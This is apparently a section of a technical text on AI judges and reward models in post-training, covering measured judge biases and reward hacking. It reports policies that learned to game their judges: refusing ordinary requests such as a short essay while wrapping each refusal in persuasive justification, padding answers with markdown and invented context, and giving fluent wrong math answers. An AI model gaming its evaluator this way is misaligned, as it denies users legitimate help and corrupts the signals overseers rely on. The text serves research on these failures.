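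The labeller didn't need to be larger than the policy, either. When the smallest PaLM 2 labelled summaries, it agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, yet raters preferred the trained policy to its starting point 68% of the time (59% after adjusting for length). A labeller this inaccurate can still help because random mistakes largely cancel out over tens of thousands of pairs, unlike a consistent preference for something irrelevant.

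Lee and colleagues also tried doing without the reward model. In this variant, which they call direct RLAIF, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is its average rating, weighted by the probability it gives to each number:

$$s(y|x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\,|\,y,x)$$

rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of the policy trained through a reward model, with the same small labeller, 60% of the time (56% adjusted). The researchers suggest two reasons: some of the judge's knowledge gets lost on the way into a reward model, and a frozen reward model goes stale during training. The judge that replaces it is fixed too, however, so direct scoring doesn't rule out drift. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and raters preferred the trained policy to its starting point 66% of the time.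 The judge's parameters stayed frozen while the policy changed, so this was not yet the self-rewarding loop, in which each improves or spoils the other.

The researchers took steps that make sense for getting a good model but remove much of what a study of drift would measure. Human raters saw each policy at only one carefully chosen point in its training. The researchers used a KL penalty, picked four high-scoring versions of each policy, asked another language model how often each beat the starting model, and read about a dozen answers themselves. They also deleted stray full stops and spaces that the policies had learned to add to the ends of summaries, possibly because the reward model scored them higher. The experiment supports the claim that AI labels did as well as human ones up to a well-chosen stopping point, but it doesn't show which policy would have deteriorated first.

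Finding that out requires human judgments of successive versions. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare 24 snapshots from their training runs, and the model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness became less harmless in the later stages. The researchers suspect that it had grown increasingly evasive. Human labels don't prevent drift when they record preferences the developer no longer holds.

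Comparing the two kinds of feedback directly also misses any fault they share. Both of Lee's trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, averaging 164 and 161 characters against 132. The two policies look equal when compared with each other. Only a comparison with the starting model, adjusted for length, shows that length accounted for more than half of each policy's lead over a 50% win rate.

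### Written critiques and rubrics

The last step in both papers was to turn a pairwise verdict into a number. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, AI feedback began with such pairwise labels and has more recently expanded to rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of marking criteria.

The evaluator in this newer work is often a *generative reward model*, a language model trained to write a critique from which a program extracts the score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the version built at DeepSeek. Given a question and some answers, the model writes principles suited to that question, criticizes the answers using those principles, and gives each answer a mark from 1 to 10. The model is trained with GRPO. When there are several answers, the reward is +1 if the model gives its highest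 mark to the answer labeled best in the preference data, and −1 otherwise. The method therefore still uses preference labels, but to train a model that writes critiques instead of one that only outputs scores.

A conventional reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, but a generative one can write several different critiques. Adding the marks from eight critiques gives a scale from 8 to 80, which separates answers that a single mark would leave tied. The principles need some selection. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o chose correctly 76.1% of the time with no principles, 75.9% with principles it had written itself, and 77.8% with principles the researchers had kept because they led to correct verdicts. A weaker model gained more, from 59.1% to 64.0% and then 68.0%. Since the researchers used the right answers to filter the principles, some of that last gain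 may come from principles that hint at those answers.

In their survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu and colleagues (a different group) find that in some settings, generative models typically judge better than conventional ones built on the same base model, but take longer. They also find that a model's skill at judging a task correlates closely with its skill at doing it, especially in mathematics and coding.

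A rubric fixes the criteria before the judge sees the answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each criterion a weight $w_j$, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. Suppose the summarizer's rubric gives three points for the article's main finding, three for inventing nothing and one for staying under 80 words. An accurate summary of 120 words earns 6/7. A rubric with the single criterion "matches the known answer" is an ordinary answer key, so the same formula covers tasks that a program can check and tasks that it can't. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study in which a mixture of the two kinds of reward did better than either alone.

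Developers rarely have people write a rubric for every question. For science questions, *Rubrics as Rewards* gives a model the question and an ideal answer, and asks for 7 to 20 criteria that a non-expert could apply without looking anything up. In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026), a model also sorts reference and candidate answers into better and worse, then writes criteria that separate the two groups. If the model's sorting favours long answers, the criteria may describe whatever long answers tend to contain.

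### Models that grade their own open-ended work

Model reports from two Chinese companies show these techniques in the training of large released models, though they don't establish what other developers do. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training that uses answer keys and tests where possible, and a "self-critique rubric reward" for work such as creative writing. The model writes several responses, compares them in pairs and ranks them using core rubrics that express the company's values, rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics that staff wrote for particular kinds of instruction. The model may weigh most of these rubrics against its own judgment of quality.

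Moonshot first taught the model to judge using collected preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the judge on the policy's answers to tasks with checkable results, expecting that a judge that got better at recognizing correct proofs would also get better at recognizing good essays. Moonshot credits this loop with improvements in creative writing and in understanding what users want. It also controlled length separately from the judge, by cutting off and penalizing responses that exceeded a limit for their type of task.

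*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek no longer uses conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the policy acts as the generative reward model, using rubric-guided data, and reinforcement learning trains its judging and answering together. DeepSeek says that this makes the scoring "highly robust" and needs few human annotations, but its description of the method gives no figures for either claim. The judging is used to train specialist models, and the final model then learns to match the output probabilities of more than ten of them, so whatever the judging rewarded can carry over to the released model.

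### What people still check

One argument for AI feedback is that human labels are hard to inspect. Training with human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of them, and Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can summarize what so many choices add up to. By contrast, anyone can read a list of sixteen principles and object to one. Principles are also quicker to change. When Anthropic stopped wanting evasive answers, its existing labels still favoured them, whereas a model can relabel a whole data set under a new principle. The model also avoids the differences in interpretation that arise among many human labellers, though it has its own biases, such as being influenced by the order in which it sees the responses. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

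The corresponding worry is that people now approve the principles but see few of the judgments. Asking for the answer a polite and friendly person would give is reasonable, but no one reading that principle would have predicted a model that tells most users they are cared for. Bai and colleagues themselves warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier to deploy models that people have not thoroughly observed. The worry is greater when the judge keeps learning, as it does at Moonshot and DeepSeek, because it may apply the same rubric differently by the end of training.

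When an AI judge writes critiques, people can sample them to check its reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that judges often reach the right verdict for a poor reason. They compared models' critiques with ones that people had written about the same pairs of answers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Right answers with bad reasoning were very rare in mathematics, but a judge choosing between two options can be right by luck or by habit. The figures are somewhat uncertain, because another model measured the similarity between critiques, and a critique can differ from a person's without being wrong.

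In one example, a human critic and a model compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The human preferred the first because the second contained historical errors. The model also chose the first, but wrote that both were factually correct and praised the first for being more comprehensive. Anyone checking only the verdict would have missed the model's mistake, and the same judge could well prefer a comprehensive answer that is wrong.

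## The measured biases of AI judges

The judge that praised a history answer for being comprehensive, but missed its errors, may have been showing a consistent bias. Researchers test for such biases by changing something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers, and checking whether the verdict changes. For training, it also matters whether the policy can produce the feature the judge favours, because an update can only reinforce features of the policy's own output.

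### Order of presentation

The usual test for position bias is to show a judge two answers, then swap their order and ask again. A judge that picks the first answer both times has changed its verdict only because the order changed. Zheng and colleagues documented the bias in 2023, in the paper that made AI judges popular.

Position bias has not gone away. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to name a winner, GPT-OSS-120B chose the same position both times in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%. Other tests give smaller figures. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's win rate differed from 50% for 21 judges, and found a gap of 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 for the small Qwen 3 8B. *Judging the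 Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of identical answers and found almost no preference for either position.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Soumik's judges could call a tie, whereas judges forced to choose between two similar summaries choose based on position. A judge that favours the first answer on some questions and the second on others will also often change its verdict when the answers are swapped, even though it picks the first answer 50% of the time overall.

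The direction of position bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order of the answers affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons. It chose whichever answer came second in both orders in 794 of them, and whichever came first in both orders in one.

Position bias does not teach a policy a habit if the developer shuffles the order of the answers, because the policy cannot control where its answer appears. The bias still makes the labels less informative, since a verdict that depends on order is little evidence about the answers themselves. It does more harm when order correlates with something else. For example, if a developer always showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the newest policy's answer second, the labels would favour the newest policy whether or not it had improved.

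### Length and formatting

A policy controls the length and appearance of its answers. A judge's bias toward longer answers is hard to measure because longer answers are often better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that comparisons alone cannot show whether a judge unfairly favors elaborate answers or those answers are in fact better, because the verdicts would be the same in both cases. Researchers therefore keep the content fixed and vary only the presentation.

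Soumik did this with two kinds of pairs. Some matched an answer with a padded version about 2.8 times as long, and others matched a plain prose answer with one that used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type). The correct verdict was always a tie. The table shows the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other answer, so zero means no bias and +1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted answer.

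| Judge | Preference for longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

All five judges did take substance into account, choosing the complete answer at least 88% of the time when the other was a cut-off version of it. Formatting may also help readers, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the markdown pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, well below the 73% to 97% for every judge except GPT-4o, though the sample is small.

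These judges are all more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested fifteen judges and found that cheap models strongly preferred wordy answers, while frontier models showed no such preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model when Google released it, doesn't fit that pattern, so developers have to test the particular judge they use. In training, a judge like Gemini 2.5 Pro would reward the summarizer for turning a fifty-word paragraph into a padded list with a heading, which is much easier to learn than choosing the right facts.

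### Earlier scores

Some systems have a model revise its answer until a judge passes it, and the judge's prompt may then contain the previous attempt's score. Psychologists call it anchoring when an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether AI judges show the same bias. Eight judges scored 20 texts of middling quality from 0 to 5. Some prompts included a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and an earlier score that the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. The text was the same with or without the note.

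The note lowered the average score for seven of the eight judges. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's by 0.71, which cut the share of texts that Claude passed by 22 percentage points. On one of these scoring tasks, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the note reduced the overall effect, though the warning improved accuracy in a separate test on classifying company data. More detailed tests, mainly on GPT-4.1, found that the exact value of the low score made little difference, so the judge may have been responding to the statement that an earlier attempt had failed.

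If training scored revisions this way, a policy would receive too little reward for improving a poor draft. The experiment used only low scores, so it does not show whether a high score would raise the mark. If it did, a policy could increase its reward by writing a favourable rating into its own answer.

### Self-preference

The most disputed of these biases is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. It would be especially a problem when a policy grades itself, because the reward would then favour whatever the policy already does.

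The best-known evidence that AI judges favor their own writing comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize them. They then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which the model had written. They averaged the results over both orders because GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of pairs when the order changed, and Llama 2 did so in 89%.

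GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries. If GPT-4's summaries are better than GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, GPT-3.5 should favour its own 30% of the time. But in every pairing, the two models' preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so at least one model in each pair was overrating its own. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with it. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship.

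Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own summaries because they recognize them, but acknowledged that a correlation cannot prove this. They also labeled each summary with an author, sometimes falsely. In one of the two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that carried their own name. In the other, the labels had no clear effect.

A judge's preference for its own answers is a bias only if their quality doesn't justify it. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues note that the gap between a judge's scores for itself and for others reflects both bias and real differences in quality, and they use separate gold judgments to estimate the quality. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a confound that remains even with gold judgments. Researchers use these to count how often a judge votes for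 its own answer when the rival answer is better. But the judge answered those questions badly, so it is likely to find them hard to mark as well. A judge that guessed would vote for its own wrong answer half the time and look badly biased, even though it would do the same for another model's wrong answer.

Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and keeps the better rival answer in place. Self-preference is then the difference

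$$P(\text{vote for own wrong answer})-P(\text{vote for another model's wrong answer})$$

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. The control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference those studies had measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 3B voted for its own wrong answers 31% of the time and for other models' wrong answers slightly more often. On the same problems, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 54% of the time, and 20 percentage points of that remained after the control.

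On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, the effect reversed. GPT-4 was about 20 percentage points less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries. That result comes from fewer than 200 cases, and another model labeled which summaries were inferior. Summaries also have no answer key, so the substitutes may have been better than the summaries they replaced.

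Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, also found bias in both directions. Of the 20 judges they tested, eight significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured those of other models. They had two other models score the judges' answers and kept only pairs with almost equal scores. They then measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders, minus a baseline of how often it chose one particular answer from a pair by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against 42%. The baseline removes the effect of order but not of style, so a judge that tends to choose detailed answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself.

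To remove style altogether, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. The models then marked their own and one another's choices without knowing whose they were. Seven of the ten gave their own choices higher average marks. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks.

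They then added labels saying who had made each item, some true and some false. Calling a set of ingredients "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. The actual source of the selection changed the score by 0.02 points, which was not significant. For research proposals, the label also raised the overall score, by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, but lowered the feasibility score.

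AI judges can favour their own output even when a rubric asks only for a yes or a no on each criterion. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve judges read programs and decide whether each would pass a given test, then checked the verdicts by running the code. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failing program as passing when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and close to 1 for several judges. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, so its ratio compares rates of an uncommon mistake.

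Pombal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's failures were harder to spot. They grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges marked them correctly, and in the three hardest groups the ratio was still between 7 and 15. This controls for how hard the programs are for the average judge to mark, but not for GPT-5 in particular. A model that misreads a problem when writing the program may misread it the same way when marking, and would then overrate its own work without favouritism. In a separate test on medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after an adjustment for its general leniency. A panel reduced self-preference but did not remove it. Pombal and colleagues expect the bias to speed up reward hacking, but did not train a policy to test this.

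It is fairly certain that telling a judge it wrote an answer changes the score. It is also fairly certain that most studies from before 2026 overstated how much judges favour their own unlabelled work, and that the remaining self-preference varies greatly between models and is sometimes negative. It is still unproven that judges favour their own work because they recognise it. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that it returned when they removed stylistic differences more thoroughly. Self-preference may therefore depend partly on what the answers say.

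For training, the cause of a judge's bias matters mostly because it determines the remedy. The author's name is easy to delete, and the effect of a label cancels out if it applies equally to every answer in a group. Neither of these helps if the judge and the policy share a style or make the same mistakes.

### When the judge's relatives wrote the training data

A judge can also favour a model that has learned from its outputs. Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's answers and then use that stronger model as the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave this bias its name in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the trained copies with one another.

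The leakage score starts with the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate exceeds it by 10 points, or 20%. The researchers average this percentage over both students.

| Relation between judge and data generator | Leakage score |
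|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures all come from pairing GPT-4o with Gemini. Pairing Llama with Gemini gave similar results, 16% to 22%, but pairing GPT-4o with Llama gave a score close to zero. Every large effect therefore involves Gemini, and GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences.

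The judges recognized their students' answers at about the rate of chance or worse, whereas a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style or formatting roughly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini. A judge can therefore favour familiar-looking answers without being able to identify their source.

Direct imitation of the generator's answers leaked far more than learning from its preferences between pairs, which gave a score of 5.2%. But the common recipe uses both, first imitation and then training on a judge's scores. If the same model supplies both, the policy starts out with the style its evaluator likes, and a final test by that model won't reveal the problem. (Whether a judge's scores can pass on its other traits is a separate question, taken up later.)

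### How small biases add up

Many of these biases would hardly matter in a single evaluation. The judge in the running example gives the longer of two equally good summaries an extra 0.1 points out of ten, so this bias could shift the measured average gap between two finished systems by at most 0.1 points.

Suppose a policy begins by writing long and short summaries equally often. Each update compares a long and a short summary of equal quality and multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring kind by $e^{0.001}$, an increase of about 0.1%. If the judge always scores the long summary 0.1 points higher, the odds of a long summary after $T$ updates are $e^{0.001T}$. If a second judge makes errors of the same size but favours the long or the short summary at random, its errors mostly cancel, and after $T$ updates the policy has typically moved only about $\sqrt{T}$ steps in either direction.

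| Updates | Long summaries, consistent bias | Typical distance from 50%, random error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.5% | 0.25 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 73% | 0.8 percentage points |
| 5,000 | 99% | 1.8 percentage points |

A judge's errors cancel out only if they are unrelated to anything the policy can repeat. Position bias meets that condition when the developer shuffles the answers, but a preference for markdown doesn't, because the policy can learn to use more markdown. Random errors still slow learning by hiding real differences in quality, but a judge that consistently prefers longer answers can do more harm than a less accurate judge whose errors are random.

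Real training limits the shift toward long summaries. With the KL penalty from the earlier example, the optimal policy would stop at odds of about seven to one, or 88% long summaries. Quality also matters, since a long summary that is worse by more than 0.1 points scores lower than the short one despite its length bonus. The policy therefore has reason to keep adding words until the next few would reduce quality by as much as they raise the bonus.

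## Whether stronger judges prevent drift

If training exploits a judge's mistakes, a judge that makes fewer mistakes should leave less to exploit. Developers can strengthen a judge by using a larger model, training it on better labels, or having it reason at length before marking. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstand more optimization, but their models produced scores without reasoning. Reasoning judges do better on fixed sets of answers, but this doesn't show how well they do in training, where the answers change in response to the marks.

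### The Meta–Yale experiment

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) compared the two kinds of judge during training. The gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges, built from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, on about 164,000 of these scores.

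The non-reasoning judges had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and learned to output the mark directly. The reasoning judges had 1.7 to 8 billion. They first learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning along with its marks, a technique called distillation, and then practised with GRPO. If the gold mark was $s$ and the judge predicted $\hat{s}$, its reward was

$$1-\frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

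so an error of one mark cost almost nothing and an error of five cost 0.31. This second stage mostly taught the judges to finish their verdicts in the right format.

Each judge then supplied the reward for policies that started from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B or Qwen3 4B. Training ran for up to 1,200 GRPO steps on prompts the judges had not seen. The gold evaluator scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

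Policies trained with non-reasoning judges followed the familiar overoptimization curve. Most eventually earned the top mark of 9 from their training judge, while their gold scores rose and then collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse and raised the peak, but policies trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge still hacked the reward severely. The researchers tried four strengths of KL penalty with that judge, and none prevented the hacking. Giving the judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the gold evaluator, did not prevent it either.

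With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. This pattern made the researchers suspect that the policies had discovered an effective strategy. When they inspected 100 examples from one Llama policy, they found that it had learned to consistently refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay, and to surround each refusal with text that made it look justified and correct.

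The gold evaluator gave these answers high marks, even though its prompt included an instruction to watch for text crafted to win a high score. Rewriting the prompt to target this pattern did not help. The same policy scored 89.6% for creative writing on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of a baseline model. That was above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and a little below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but the policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. Repeating the training with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers produced a Llama policy that scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, again through manipulative answers. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did less well on the benchmark, so not every run produces an exploit that works this widely.

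### Why agreement on a test set misled

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the gold evaluator on 738 stored answers. The table shows that agreement (100 is perfect, 0 is chance) alongside what happened in training.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold evaluator | Policy's gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
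| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, but lower on average than with full |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning learned without distillation | 86.0 | Collapsed |

The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter judge did, but the policies trained with it ended with far higher gold scores. An 8-billion-parameter judge that learned to reason without copying the gold evaluator agreed with that evaluator as much as the 4-billion-parameter judge did, but its policies collapsed. The stored answers, like the held-out comparisons used to test reward models, were too similar to the judges' training data to reveal the difference.

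Whether a judge copied the gold evaluator's reasoning at length predicted the result better than how often the two agreed. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that supervising a judge's reasoning, as well as its verdicts, can be critical. A less encouraging explanation is that a judge that copies another model's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so both overrate the same answers. If so, both groups of policies drifted from what users wanted, and they differed less than their curves suggest, because the gold evaluator could detect the drift only when its weaknesses differed from the training judge's. Human ratings of the policies at successive stages would help show which explanation is right.

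Two other papers found that a judge's accuracy does not fully predict how useful it is in training. Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, argue that many correct verdicts rest on poor reasoning, which undermines judges once reinforcement learning begins. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, used four automatic checkers to reward a model that answered medical questions from retrieved documents. Whether a checker gave a usable training signal depended on how its outputs were distributed during training and was not determined by its accuracy on held-out examples. One reason is that in GRPO, if a checker gives every answer in a group the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group, however accurate the checker is elsewhere.

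### Experiments with known answers

The Meta–Yale experiment used only another model as its standard. Mathematics problems allow a firmer test because the researcher can withhold the answer key from the judge and still use it to measure the policy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) did this with GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight reference-free judges in twelve pairings. Training used no KL penalty, and the reward came from the probability the judge gave to "Yes" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

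Wang set each judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start, then tracked its false-positive rate, the share of wrong solutions it accepted. These are some of the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of held-out problems before this training.

| Judge | False-positive rate at start | False-positive rate, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
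| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within the Qwen family, a larger judge helped a great deal. Across families, size didn't reliably predict how well a judge would do. The OLMo judge had as many parameters as the best Qwen judge but ended up accepting nearly twice the share of wrong solutions. The accepted errors were often small slips in fluent work. In one solution that the Qwen 7B judge accepted, the policy got every step right until the end, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

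The best judge prevented the damage that weaker ones did, but it did not make the policies better at mathematics. Average accuracy never rose by as much as four percentage points, about the size of the noise, in any of the twelve pairings. When Wang used the answer key as the reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with the key, so its lack of progress can't be blamed on the judges.

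Some researchers expect judges to be harder to hack the stronger they are relative to the policy. Wang planned two comparisons to test this, and in both, the pairing with the larger size gap reached the hacking threshold sooner. In one, a pairing whose judge was 6.3 times the policy's size reached it about 3.5 times sooner than a pairing whose judge was 4.9 times the policy's size. The study's twelve pairings are too few to rule the theory out, and only one used a judge smaller than its policy.

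Judges that were initially better at ranking right solutions above wrong ones tended to be exploited less deeply in training, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the twelve pairings, though the uncertainty is wide. This seems to conflict with the Meta–Yale result, but Wang tested the judges on the policies' own solutions and compared their judgments with the ground truth, whereas Liu and colleagues used stored answers and another model's grades. A test is probably more predictive when its answers come from the policy that the judge will train.

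Adding judges doesn't reliably prevent drift either. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, collected wrong GSM8K answers that Qwen3 policies had learned to give while training on verdicts from their own model family. The answers also convinced Llama and Gemma judges and larger judges of up to 14 billion parameters, and a strict panel drawn from three model families still accepted 55% of them. Zhou suppressed the policies' reasoning, which held their accuracy at about 20% and left unusually many wrong answers to exploit. Pass rate can't exceed accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers, so the gap is at most 10 percentage points for a policy that is right 90% of the time.

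A model trained with a strong judge may also learn less than the judge's knowledge would suggest. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or admit ignorance. Models graded with an answer key or by a far stronger judge were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than a method that needs no training, which samples 32 answers from the original model and abstains where they disagree. The grader's knowledge added about one corrected answer per hundred questions.

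### A judge that had the answer

Giving the judge the correct answer should remove most of these difficulties, and usually does. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an exception found by accident among 16 training runs, which combined four models with four reward mixtures. In one run, Qwen3 4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, while GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer. Nothing unusual happened for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct rose from about 30% to 95%. On SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions not used in training, it rose from about 5% to 95%.

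Su checked a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training. GPT-4o passed 31.3% of the answers, up from 5.3% before training but far below the curve's peak. Only 6.7% contained the reference answer, down from 8.0%. The model had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections of invented context, but it had learned no more facts.

To test whether the layout was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat the untrained model's answers without changing their content, and the pass rate rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The rewriting may have added some correct facts, so formatting might not explain the whole rise. Grading the hacked answers five times gave almost the same result each time (32% to 34%), so averaging repeated verdicts would not have exposed the problem.

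Of the five judges in Soumik's test of paired answers, GPT-4o had the weakest preference for markdown, so that test would have given little warning of this hack. In Su's runs, GPT-4o instead compared an answer with a reference, using a long prompt full of worked examples. Su replaced that prompt with a five-line one that asks only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the behaviour again in many later runs. The shorter prompt may well be safer, but the hack originally occurred in only one of 16 runs, so its absence since then is weaker evidence than it first appears.

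### The judge's own ability to solve the task

In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) model a judge without an answer key as a solver. The judge works out its own answer, which is right with probability $c$, and accepts the policy's answer only if the two match. Suppose the question has $k$ possible answers, and the judge's mistakes are independent of the policy's and spread evenly over the wrong options. The judge then accepts a right answer with probability $c$ and a wrong one with probability $(1-c)/(k-1)$.

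The usual measure of how well a judge separates the two is the AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For this judge it is

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+c-\frac{1-c}{k-1}\right)$$

A judge that can solve 70% of four-option questions accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.8. A judge that solves 25%, the same as guessing, has an AUC of 0.5, and its verdicts carry no information. With free-form answers, two independent mistakes almost never coincide, so the AUC is about $(1+c)/2$, where $c$ is the fraction of questions the judge can solve.

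In practice this is an upper limit, because models make similar mistakes. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the judge's own answer matches a wrong answer from the policy. The AUC is then $\frac{1}{2}(1+c-\rho)$, so if $\rho$ is 0.3 in the four-option example, the AUC falls from 0.8 to 0.7. Training makes these matches more common, because a wrong answer earns a reward only when it matches the judge's. A policy that always gave the judge's own answer would pass every time but be right 70% of the time. Under these assumptions, a reference-free judge can raise a weaker policy towards its own level but does not reward it for surpassing that level.

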